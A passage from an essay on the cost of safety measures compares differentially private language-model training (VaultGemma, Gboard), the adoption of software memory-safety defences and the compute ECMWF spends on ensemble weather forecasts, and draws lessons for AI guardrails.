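P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one training item can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ for failures. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and developers call the ε they are willing to accept their privacy budget.

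ε limits how much an attacker can learn from the model about whether a particular message was in the training data. If we ignore δ, access to the model can multiply the odds the attacker gives to the message having been there by at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest change in the odds | Certainty limit, starting from 50% | Certainty limit, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.3% |
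| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 96% |

At ε = 2 the attacker always keeps some real doubt, but at ε = 10 the theorem does not rule out near certainty. These upper limits on what the attacker can learn hold even if the attacker has the model's weights and controls all the rest of the training data. In practice, an attacker would usually learn much less.

### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

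Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, showed how to train neural networks with this guarantee. Their method changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. Pick a random batch, giving each example the same probability q of inclusion.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example. The gradient is the list of weight changes that would most quickly reduce the error on that example.
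3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g / max(1, |g|/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the weights with this noisy average.
6. Add the step's privacy loss to a running total, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

With C = 4, a gradient of length 12 shrinks to length 4, so even a very unusual example can't shift the sum by more than 4. If σ is also 4, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 16, which hides whether the example was included.

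A more careful analysis can give a lower running total of privacy loss for the same training run. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34. Abadi and colleagues tracked the privacy loss more precisely and proved ε = 1.26, a far stronger guarantee, without changing the model or its compute.

The differential privacy theorem applies to any network and any data, and it doesn't require the set of hypotheses considered to include a true one. An approximate posterior can invalidate Bengio's bound on harm without any sign that it has, but an engineer who adds less noise during training can calculate exactly how much weaker the privacy guarantee becomes.

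### Where the costs arise

Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch, which chips can compute without separating the examples. Private training needs each example's gradient separately, which takes more memory and time. Abadi and colleagues found that the slowdown was modest for simple layers but large for the convolutional layers common in image classifiers, so they trained those layers on a different dataset that they treated as public.

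Batches also have to be very large. The noise doesn't grow with the number of examples, so averaging over a larger batch shrinks it. Google's billion-parameter model used σ = 0.614 and about 518,000 examples per batch. Across a billion coordinates, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about 0.04 × C. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 × C, or 19 times the longest average gradient that clipping allows. Training would then be close to a random walk.

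Private training also lowers accuracy. On handwritten digits, an ordinary network reached 98.3%, while private ones reached 97% at ε = 8, 95% at ε = 2 and 90% at ε = 0.5. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% at ε = 8 and 67% at ε = 2. Methods have improved since these 2016 results, but some loss of accuracy remains.

### VaultGemma and its scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels to measure how the effects of differentially private training change with model size. They used the results to predict the best way to divide a given amount of compute among model size, batch size and number of steps.

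For the same compute, the best private models are much smaller than the best ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is around 100 million parameters with privacy, compared with 10 billion without it. Private training also typically needs 1,000 to 100,000 tokens of text per parameter for ε between 1 and 10, while ordinary training works well with about 20.

More compute helps only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond roughly 10²⁰ operations, which suits a model of 114 million parameters. Further improvement requires data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. Past that point, no amount of extra compute can recover the lost performance, so Leike's method of expressing a performance tax as extra compute no longer works.

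Google used a revised version of these laws to plan VaultGemma (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips and processed an estimated 53 trillion tokens in examples of 1,024 tokens each, or about four passes over a 13-trillion-token dataset. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The same compute could have trained an ordinary model with roughly 50 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

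The result performs about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion, not private) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, not private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, estimate the gap at roughly five years. That is a fair summary, although VaultGemma scores below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer design and training recipe than VaultGemma, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference between them.

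Private training can also make a model's writing less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on recent Wikipedia articles and asked it to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, an automated checker rated 37.7% of claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not measurably improve accuracy on those topics.

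When the private model hadn't learned a fact, it made up a false one instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, some of which lead to false statements. VaultGemma was also less factual than the ordinary Gemma models. For a medical product, a proved privacy guarantee might not be worth having if the model also makes up more of what it tells doctors.

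### Why Google could afford it in a keyboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses language models to suggest the next word and correct mistakes. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) explains that the best training data for this is what people type. That text is also among the most private data a company could use.

Google's first protection was federated learning, in which each phone computes an update to the model and sends Google the update instead of the text. But *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that the words people had typed, and often whole sentences, could be recovered from the training of the type of model Gboard uses. Google had earlier added clipping and noise to some models and tested them for memorisation, but it had no formal privacy guarantee for them.

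A guarantee was hard to obtain because the 2016 method relies on choosing examples at random. Google can't choose phones at random, since they take part only when charging and on an unmetered connection. It therefore switched to an algorithm that coordinates the noise across training rounds and whose proof doesn't need random selection. The proof instead depends on the number and spacing of each phone's contributions, so Google made phones wait, usually two to six days, before contributing again.

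Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, reported that all of Gboard's neural models for next-word prediction had formal privacy guarantees, and that every future launch of a Gboard neural language model would require one. They adopted this policy largely because they had trained more than twenty such models and found that the guarantee did little harm to the product when enough phones took part in training.

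Live tests support this. In US English, the private model was 0.11% more accurate than the ordinary neural network it replaced, although users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often. In Brazilian Portuguese, both measures rose slightly. Accuracy rose by 8% to 12% in five European languages, but the private networks there replaced older models based on counts of word sequences, so those gains are weak evidence about the effect of privacy.

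These models have only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, less than a hundredth of VaultGemma's size, so they need less noise in total. Each language had an estimated 0.8 million to 16.6 million eligible phones, which made large batches possible. Google could raise the noise multiplier σ from 0.54 to 7 with no loss of quality by using 6,500 phones per round instead of 500. This took 13 times as much computation per round, but most of it ran on users' phones while they were charging, so it cost Google little.

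Google has since moved most of this work to its own servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it to sealed hardware (a trusted execution environment) that runs only programs named in a public log. Outsiders can now check that those programs add the promised noise. Because the data arrive before training starts, the system can also space out each phone's contributions to give the best guarantee. Daly and colleagues report faster training and better accuracy at smaller values of ε.

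Google so began paying for more of the computation itself, and got both a better product and a stronger guarantee. But the guarantee now depends on hardware as well as mathematics, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current sealed hardware has known security limitations.

### How the parameters can weaken the guarantee

A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy while choosing parameters that guarantee very little. For seven Gboard models that re-rank suggested words, ε was between 5.1 and 9.6. Taken literally, an ε of 9 would allow an attacker's certainty to rise from 50% to 99.99%. The typical leak should be much smaller, because with δ at only 10⁻¹⁰, ε describes a near-worst case. By a related measure, Xu and colleagues found Gboard's guarantees stronger than the US Census Bureau's.

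Weakening the guarantee doesn't proportionally reduce the extra compute needed. McKenna and colleagues found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters at ε = 1,000 was still closer to the ratio for ε = 1 than to the ratio for ordinary training. An ε that large offers no meaningful formal protection against an attacker trying to learn whether an example was in the data. It may still help prevent attackers from reconstructing whole examples, but a developer would be using a lot of extra compute for a much weaker guarantee.

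What counts as one item matters as much as ε. Gboard's guarantee covers everything a phone contributes, which for most people means everything they type, while VaultGemma's covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. The general rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of items, so if five sequences contain the same person's address, ε for that address is 10 instead of 2. Google's training mixture could include one document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate item. Sinha and McKenna agree that protecting all of a user's data as one item would be better where developers can tell whose data is whose, but text from the web rarely shows this.

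Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested VaultGemma by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead used about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model twice as large.

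Neither result contradicts the theorem, which guarantees little protection for repeated text. Private training lowered the rate at which models recited such text by only about 30%, though many people would take "differentially private" to mean that a model can't recite its training data. Diwan and colleagues also got verifiable personal details in 2 of 200 attempts with simple prompts, but they couldn't show that these came from the training data.

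Some guarantees cover only part of the training. Google first trained the Gboard models on public web text without privacy protection, and Xu and colleagues did not count the privacy lost in a modest amount of tuning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning of a large language model can create a false sense of security, because it does not protect data the model memorised before fine-tuning.

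### Cheaper substitutes and what customers ask for

Developers can also reduce memorisation by deleting duplicate passages before training, which needs little compute and no change to the training method. According to Diwan and colleagues, earlier research found that models almost never reproduce a passage that appeared only once in the training data. VaultGemma's guarantee also protects such passages best, so deduplication may prevent much of the same leakage with a tiny fraction of the compute.

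A filter can also remove personal details from the training data. OpenAI released a small model for this purpose, Privacy Filter, in April 2026. If a filter had a tenth as many parameters as the model being trained and read all the data once, it would add about 3% to the training compute. Developers can also check a model's answers and block any that match known training text, although a check for exact copies will miss lightly reworded text.

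All of these methods are heuristics. A filter can miss an unusual identifier, and deduplication can miss the same fact in different words. But these methods barely reduce the model's performance. Other changes in training have also reduced memorisation, which has declined from one generation of Google's ordinary Gemma models to the next without differential privacy.

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have announced a leading general-purpose model trained from the start with differential privacy. VaultGemma was the largest open model trained this way when Google released it, and researchers studying private pretraining still used it as their example in 2026. A lab that trained its flagship model this way would have to accept a far less capable model. Software is a smaller obstacle, since Google has published many of the tools it used.

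The law has not forced labs to accept that loss. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to protect personal data but does not prescribe differential privacy, so they can use less demanding methods.

Business customers are asking for a different protection. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that they worry about what AI companies see and keep when employees use a model. The Canadian company Cohere responded with sealed hardware that hides prompts even from Cohere. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI began testing a similar service with a few business customers in November 2026.

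Businesses pay for this hardware to keep their own prompts and answers secret, but it does not protect data the model memorised in training. Private pretraining would mostly protect people whose writing was on the web, many of whom are not customers and have no way to pay for it. Gboard is an exception, because the people whose typing trains the models also use the keyboard, and they could stop using it if they no longer trusted Google with what they type.

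## Memory protection in software and which defences were adopted

Developers of operating systems and web browsers had to choose between proved protections and faster, weaker ones long before AI companies did. They wrote most of this software in C and C++, which leave programmers to manage memory themselves. A program may write past the end of the memory it set aside for some data, or keep using memory it has already released. These mistakes can corrupt unrelated data, and attackers have exploited them for more than 30 years to steal information or take over computers. Google (2025) estimated that memory errors make up 75% of the flaws used in zero-day attacks, which take place before a fix exists.

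A program can catch memory errors by checking every use of memory, and researchers have proved that some methods of checking work. But the checks slow programs down, and for decades most software companies chose weaker protections that barely affected speed.

### The 10% rule

In 2013, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, compared the known defences by how much they protected, how much they slowed programs, and how well they worked with existing software. Their comparison included these:

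| Defence | How it works | Average overhead | Highest overhead | In wide use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable data | The processor refuses to run data as if it were code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation | Parts of a program sit at unpredictable places in memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | A secret value next to sensitive data reveals some overwriting | 0% | 5% | Yes |
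| Shadow stack | The program keeps a second copy of the addresses it must return to | 5% | 12% | No |
| Full address randomisation on 32-bit processors | The main program also moves, not just its libraries | 10% | 26% | No |
| Write integrity testing | Each instruction can overwrite only certain data | 10% | 25% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | The program can jump only to approved places in its code | 16% | 45% | No |
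| Baggy Bounds Checking | The program checks that memory addresses stay within the right block of data | 60% | 127% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | The program checks every memory access for both kinds of error | 116% | 300% | No |

SoftBound with CETS is the closest counterpart to a Bayesian guardrail, because its developers proved that it enforces complete memory safety. It also had the highest overhead. The guarantee holds only if every part of the program includes the checks, so one unprotected library can undermine it. The three defences in wide use were heuristics, and attackers had already found ways around all of them.

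Szekeres and colleagues concluded that protections with an overhead above roughly 10% are seldom widely adopted in production software. They added that some people put the limit at 5%, and cited the rules of a Microsoft security contest as support.

The evidence for this rule is fairly thin. Each tool's developers reported its overhead using different machines and test programs, and Szekeres and colleagues call the figures rough estimates. Their best example is Linux, where most versions randomised only the location of libraries because moving the main program as well would have slowed it by about 10% on average.

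The 10% figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measured threshold. All the adopted defences had an average overhead that rounds to zero, so the comparison fits a 1% limit equally well. Szekeres and colleagues also blame poor compatibility with existing software for the failure of write integrity testing and control-flow integrity to be adopted, and both had fairly low overheads. Of the defences that companies had not adopted, only Baggy Bounds Checking had no compatibility problem listed, and its overhead was 60%.

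### Why companies left the checks off

The computer scientist John Regehr had been asking for years why nobody used memory safety tools in production if memory bugs were so expensive. Regehr, in *Memory Safe C/C++*, offers four possible answers:

- Slowdowns cost more than the security flaws they would prevent.
- Slowdowns cost less than the flaws, but people act as if they cost more, because they feel a slowdown immediately and a breach comes later.
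- The tools aren't ready, perhaps because they crash or raise false alarms.
- Companies stick with unsafe software out of inertia.

The second answer can apply even to a company that knows the odds. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on computing and has a 10% chance each year of a breach costing $150 million. A protection with a 10% overhead would cost $10 million a year and, if it stopped every breach, save an average of $15 million a year. But in nine years out of ten, no breach would have happened anyway, so managers would see the expense and no benefit.

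Regehr proposed turning on the best available tool by default in a major open-source operating system such as Ubuntu, and expected that researchers would quickly find ways to reduce the overhead once the tool had many users. Szekeres replied in the comments that the strongest tools still made programs two to four times slower. Szekeres added that hardware support would fundamentally change the situation, but that nobody should simply wait for it. Another commenter said that even a C++ library with bounds checks, which confirm that each access stays inside the right block of data, was too slow for testing, let alone production.

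These explanations lead to different predictions. If protections really slow software too much, companies should adopt them once the overhead falls. If companies give too little weight to future breaches, a sudden public danger should change their minds. Both have happened since 2013, and hardware has provided a third route to adoption.

### Adoption through falling cost

C++ programs keep much of their data in containers from a standard library. A hardened version of the library adds bounds checks to these containers. Google turned on the hardened version in Chrome in 2022 and later made it the default across its servers, including those for Search and Gmail. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average overhead of 0.30%, which the company found surprisingly low.

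The overhead is this small partly because the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, removes any check it can show to be redundant. Engineers also found one unnecessary check whose removal cut the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%. After a safety review, a few speed-critical pieces of code still skip the checks.

The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, and crashes caused by invalid memory access fell by 30%. Developers notice these benefits even if there is never an attack. Still, Google describes the rollout as a substantial commitment of computing resources. A company with a million servers would need 3,000 machines to cover an overhead of 0.3%.

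Other developers have followed. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes how Google worked with Apple on the hardened library. Herb Sutter, a C++ expert, reports that the library already runs across Apple's platforms and that the C++26 standard includes a hardened library.

This history fits the 10% rule, but companies adopted a much narrower protection than the one Regehr wanted. The library checks cover only the library's own data structures, and they don't catch most uses of memory the program has already freed. Google acknowledges that these checks will not make C++ fully memory-safe.

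Memory-safe languages offer broader protection. The Rust compiler rules out most memory errors before a program runs, so fewer checks are needed to catch them while it runs. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues considered it unrealistic to rewrite the world's billions of lines of C and C++ code. Google avoided most of that work in Android by using Rust mainly for new code.

Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Their number had already dropped from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory vulnerabilities per line as Android's C and C++ code. The exact ratio is uncertain because the Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines.

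Rust also saved developers time. Compared with C++ changes, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and Google had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. The comparison was not randomised, but many of the developers wrote both languages. Vander Stoep says that Google adopted Rust for security and that the effect on productivity was the biggest surprise. In the terms used for AI, the safety tax that Google expected turned out to be negative.

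### Adoption in a public emergency

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws in processors from all the major manufacturers. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting them early. Wrong predictions leave traces that can expose one program's private data to another. Unlike memory corruption, these flaws are in the hardware, but fixing them also slows computers down.

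Within about a week, Microsoft had released fixes for 41 of the 45 Windows editions it supported. In *Understanding the performance impact of Spectre and Meltdown mitigations on Windows Systems*, Microsoft told customers to expect single-digit percentage slowdowns on recent PCs, noticeable slowdowns on some older ones and a larger effect on servers.

Two years later, the overhead on many machines was still above 10%. Phoronix's *Looking At The Linux Performance Two Years After Spectre / Meltdown Mitigations* tested programs that the fixes affect. Four older Intel processors ran them at 84% to 88% of their unprotected speed, so the same work took 14% to 19% longer. A newer processor with some fixes built into the hardware ran them at 97% of its unprotected speed.

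Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, found a similar improvement on tests that make heavy use of the operating system, where the overhead fell from more than 30% on older processors to less than 3% on newer ones. On a test of JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, the overhead stayed at about 20% because even the newest processors still had the flaws responsible.

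These cases show that companies will accept overheads above 10% for at least some kinds of work, but they don't entirely refute the rule. Behrens found that the processor fixes added no significant overhead to a few compute-heavy programs running on their own. The 2013 comparison relied mainly on compute-heavy tests, so the fixes might have passed by that standard.

Even in the emergency, companies also did not accept the slowdown that complete protection would cause. The talk summary *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022) explains that a complete fix would require processors to clear several internal data stores very often and to pause neighbouring cores. It calls the resulting slowdown "unacceptable" in realistic conditions.

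Some developers have since removed protections. *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025) reports that Ubuntu removed a protection for graphics processors and gained up to 20% in speed. Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, had agreed that protection in the core of the operating system was enough.

New processor flaws keep adding to the performance overhead of security fixes. Phoronix's *The Surprising Spectre BHI Mitigation Performance Impact On Meteor Lake* (2026) found Intel's Meteor Lake processors running at 93% of their launch speed, and suggested a later Spectre fix as one possible reason. daily.dev's summary of Phoronix's 2026 tests reports much lower overheads on newer Intel generations, but even the latest still needs fixes for four kinds of flaw. In August 2026, Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reported a way around the most recent fixes.

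### Adoption through hardware that hides the cost

Szekeres and colleagues excluded defences that needed new hardware from their comparison because they considered adding it unrealistic. Yet non-executable data, one of the three defences already in wide use, had almost no overhead because processors supported it.

In 2019, the chip designer Arm published a specification for memory tagging. The system gives each block of memory a secret tag, and the processor stops any program that tries to use a block without the matching tag. Arm intended this for finding bugs, and Apple spent five years turning an improved version into a permanent defence.

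Apple launched the resulting protection in September 2025 on every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* says that the protection covers the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes at all times. Apple now also lists the protection for M5 processors, used in newer Macs and iPads. By comparison, Google offers memory tagging on Android only to people who opt in to a programme for users at high risk.

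Apple's protection uses chip area, processor speed and memory to store the tags. Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal but gives no percentage. Customers can't easily measure the overhead because the protection comes with a new phone, which may be faster than their old one. The iPhone is therefore a poor test of the 10% rule, but it shows that a company can absorb overhead its customers might have resisted in a software update.

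Apple also limited how often the processor has to check tags. Larger blocks are protected by the software that controls where data goes in memory, and tags are used only for the smaller blocks that this software can't separate. The approach resembles a cascade of AI safety checks, but it is more reliable in one respect, because the size of every block is known, while a filter for AI actions has to rely on estimates of which ones are dangerous.

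Apple rejected the fastest mode of the original tagging design, which reports errors after a delay and so gives an attacker time to act. It put this much into the defence even though, by its own account, the spyware it wanted to stop targets very few people. This is encouraging for AI safety because it shows a company working to prevent a harm that most customers will never face. But Apple designs the chip, the operating system and the phone, and its reputation depends partly on security, so other companies may have less reason to do the same.

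No theorem rules out attacks on systems that use memory tagging. Apple's evidence is that its own attack team, after years of trying, could not rebuild any of the past attacks it studied so that they worked against the new system. Such evidence can become outdated. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert argue in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* that memory defences often fail in conditions their designers did not expect. Nvidia's graphics processors, which many AI companies use, still lack basic protections that ordinary processors have had for two decades.

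### How far the comparison applies to AI labs

Regehr's second explanation fits AI labs at least as well as software companies. A lab pays for a safety method immediately, while the disaster it is meant to prevent may be years away or never happen. Falling costs have also helped in AI, where Anthropic reduced the estimated overhead of its safety classifiers from about 24% to about 1%.

AI labs could change methods more easily than companies with decades of old C++ code, because labs train new models often and could adopt a new method each time. A Bayesian predictor that needs training from scratch would still be a large change, but it would not require rewriting a billion lines of software.

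However, the reductions in overhead worked differently in the two fields. A compiler removes a redundant bounds check only after establishing that the access is safe, so the program runs faster without losing protection. Faster Bayesian inference usually gives up part of the guarantee, because an approximate posterior can drop a hypothesis that no one has shown to be false.

Near-exact Bayesian inference also adds far more compute than memory checking did. The strongest memory checks made programs two to four times slower, a slowdown small enough for better compilers and special circuits to reduce. The near-exact posterior for a small image classifier took about 122,000 times as much compute as ordinary training. Faster general-purpose chips would not reduce that ratio, because they speed up ordinary training too. Regehr could point to spare processor cores and memory in home computers, but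 a lab could use any spare compute to train a more capable model.

AI labs would also find it harder to measure the benefits. Google could count the bugs it found and the crashes it avoided within months. A guardrail against rare catastrophes might run for years without blocking one, and nobody could tell whether it was working or there had been nothing to block. A lab could measure false alarms and slower answers much sooner, and both would count against the guardrail.

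An emergency might persuade labs to accept a high overhead, as it persuaded processor and software companies in 2018. But those companies learned of the processor flaws months before the public did and used the time to prepare fixes, and researchers had demonstrated the danger without causing a disaster. If the first convincing evidence of an AI danger is a catastrophe, labs will accept the overhead too late to help its victims. Even after a less serious incident, labs could install only protections that already work, and nobody has yet built a Bayesian guardrail for a leading model.

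## Ensemble weather forecasts and why forecasters paid for uncertainty

Software companies seldom accepted protections that added more than 10% overhead, but weather forecasters now accept about 5,000% to learn how uncertain their forecasts are. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many European countries fund jointly, runs its weather model 51 times for each 15-day forecast, although a single run would give a prediction. The 51 runs form an ensemble. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, they share one model and differ mainly in their starting states.

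### Why one run is not enough

A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which is never exact because observations contain errors and leave gaps. If X is the state and dX/dt = F(X) describes how it changes, a small error δX grows according to

d(δX)/dt = (dF/dX) × δX

For the atmosphere, dF/dX depends on X, so the same error can fade in one weather pattern and grow rapidly in another. In *Ensemble Forecasting*, Leutbecher and Palmer (2007) compared pairs of forecasts that started from estimates made 12 hours apart. At first, the differences between the forecasts doubled about every two days. After about 20 days, the two forecasts were almost as different as two randomly chosen states of the atmosphere.

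A forecasting system can therefore be good on average and still fail badly on a particular day. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Palmer, 2018) gives the example of the October 1987 storm, which forecasters still had not predicted hours before it struck southern England. Palmer, who led the development of ECMWF's ensemble, argues that a more detailed model would not prevent such failures. A warning that the forecast was doubtful would not have helped much either, because people needed to know that a violent storm was possible.

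Forecasters estimate the probability of a storm by running a weather model from a sample of plausible starting states. If 10 of 50 runs produce a storm, they estimate its probability at 20%. They use a sample because solving Liouville's equation, which describes how the probability of every possible outcome changes over time, is impractical for a weather model. According to Leutbecher and Palmer, it is impractical even with 100 variables, and the weather models of 2007 had between a million and 100 million.

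### How forecasters choose the runs

This sampling would converge to the right probabilities if forecasters had a perfect model and knew how likely each starting error was, but neither condition holds. In 1979, Tony Hollingsworth at ECMWF tried adding random noise to the starting state, but the model smoothed the noise away and the runs stayed too similar. Palmer, Buizza and colleagues (2007) write in *The Ensemble Prediction System* that no theory supplied realistic distributions for the starting errors, and that plain random sampling had always given too little variation.

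ECMWF instead looked for the small changes that would grow fastest. Over a day or two, a matrix A approximately describes how a small change develops:

δX(later) = A × δX(now)

The leading eigenvectors of AᵀA, called singular vectors, are the initial disturbances that grow most. The US weather service used a simpler method called breeding. It ran the model with a small disturbance, shrank the resulting difference back to the disturbance's original size, and repeated this until fast-growing disturbances dominated.

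Both methods resemble Bengio's suggestion of searching for hypotheses that an approximate posterior has missed. But disturbances chosen because they grow quickly are not random draws from the true distribution of errors, so the share of runs with a storm may not equal the storm's probability.

The model is also a source of uncertainty. For example, it can't represent individual clouds, so it uses formulas to approximate their combined effect. In 1998, ECMWF began adding a random term proportional to the total effect of all such formulas. The Canadian weather service had already been varying the formulas' settings from run to run.

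An ensemble combines principled physics with heuristic choices about which errors to include. No theorem guarantees that events forecast at 20% probability happen 20% of the time, so forecasters have to check.

### What the extra runs cost

ECMWF and the US National Meteorological Center both began issuing ensemble forecasts in December 1992. *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (Buizza and Richardson, 2017) reports that ECMWF started with 33 runs, three days a week, on a grid with points about 320 km apart, and increased the number of runs to 51 in 1996. About ten runs are enough for a good average forecast, but probabilities improve clearly up to about 50. Beyond that, more runs help mainly with rare events. An event with a true probability of 1% would be missing from all 51 runs about 60% of the time, even with perfect sampling.

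The US centre's supercomputer was nearly full, so it paid for the ensemble by making its main forecast less detailed after the sixth day. Tracton and Kalnay (1993), in *Operational Ensemble Prediction at the National Meteorological Center*, had tested a similar change on 39 forecasts and found virtually no loss of skill for days six to ten. The coarser model ran about nine times faster. If one forecast day at full resolution counts as one unit of compute, the daily schedule changed as follows:

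| Runs | Compute before | Compute after |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 10 | 6.7 |
| Second forecast, extended from 3 days to 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Coarse forecasts, increased from one to three | 1.1 | 4 |
| Total | 14.1 | 14.7 |

Forecasters also used runs from the previous two days, which gave them 14 predictions for the following ten days with a computing overhead of about 4%. Tracton and Kalnay called the change "computer resources neutral".

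For 30 years, ECMWF ran its ensemble at lower resolution than its single forecast. Its director-general, Florence Rabier, said this was because ensembles require so much computation. In June 2023, ECMWF reduced the ensemble's grid spacing from 18 km to 9 km, matching the single forecast, and reported an eightfold increase in compute. That increase is consistent with halving the spacing, which requires four times as many grid points and about twice as many time steps.

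The 51 coarse runs therefore needed about as much compute as 6.4 detailed ones (51/8). Adding them to the single detailed forecast increased compute by roughly 640%, whereas adding 51 detailed runs would have increased it by 5,100%. This estimate assumes that all the forecasts have the same length and number of vertical layers. In 2017, the ensemble forecast 15 days ahead instead of 10 but used 91 layers instead of 137, and these differences roughly cancel.

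In June 2023, a new supercomputer allowed ECMWF to run the whole ensemble at 9 km instead of saving compute with a coarser resolution. Lang, Schepers and Rodwell (2023), in *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions*, report better forecasts of surface temperature, wind and tropical cyclones. According to ECMWF's *Model upgrade increases skill and unifies medium-range resolutions*, the centre planned to merge the single forecast with the ensemble's undisturbed run. The ensemble would then add 50 runs to the single forecast, a compute overhead of 5,000%.

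Some people at ECMWF did not want to spend computing power even on the coarse ensemble. Palmer recalls colleagues arguing that it should go towards improving the single forecast, and that some thought probabilities would be unusable in practice. He worried for years that ECMWF would cancel the ensemble, and only at a conference in 2014 did he feel sure that it would continue.

Forecasters could estimate probabilities statistically from a single run and the record of past errors, which took much less compute. But NCEP, as the US centre is now called, reported that this worked markedly worse than an ensemble.

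### Checking the probabilities every day

A common test is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80%. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 when it rains and 0.64 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.16. One who says 100% averages 0.20, so false certainty makes the score worse.

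For quantities such as temperature, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [P(x) − H(x − x₀)]² dx

P(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, x₀ is the observed value, and H is 0 below x₀ and 1 above it. For a single forecast with no stated uncertainty, the score equals the size of the error, so forecasters can compare single runs with ensembles directly.

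To detect too little spread, forecasters compare the variation among the runs with the error of the ensemble's average. In a well-calibrated ensemble of 50, the two should be nearly equal over many days. Forecasters also count how often the real weather falls outside the range of all the runs. With 51 runs, this should happen about 2/52, or 4%, of the time.

ECMWF's early ensemble failed the first test because its spread was too small after seven days outside the tropics and after only three days within them. Larger starting disturbances would have corrected the spread on later days but made it too large in the first few. The developers therefore concluded that they had left out errors in the model itself, and they added the random physics term. Palmer reports that a later version of this term extended useful probability forecasts in the tropics by about four days.

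In 2016, the spread of ECMWF's ensemble closely matched its forecast errors for a standard measure of large-scale weather, while the US and British ensembles still had too little spread. Forecasters had new results to check against every day, but they still found calibration errors much easier to detect than to fix.

Buizza and Richardson found that ECMWF's five-day ensemble forecasts of large-scale weather in 2017 were as good as its three-day forecasts in 2001. The ensemble method accounts for only part of this improvement, because better models and more observations also contributed.

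### What users do with a probability

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. Taking it always costs C, while doing nothing costs p × L on average, so it pays to act when

p > C/L

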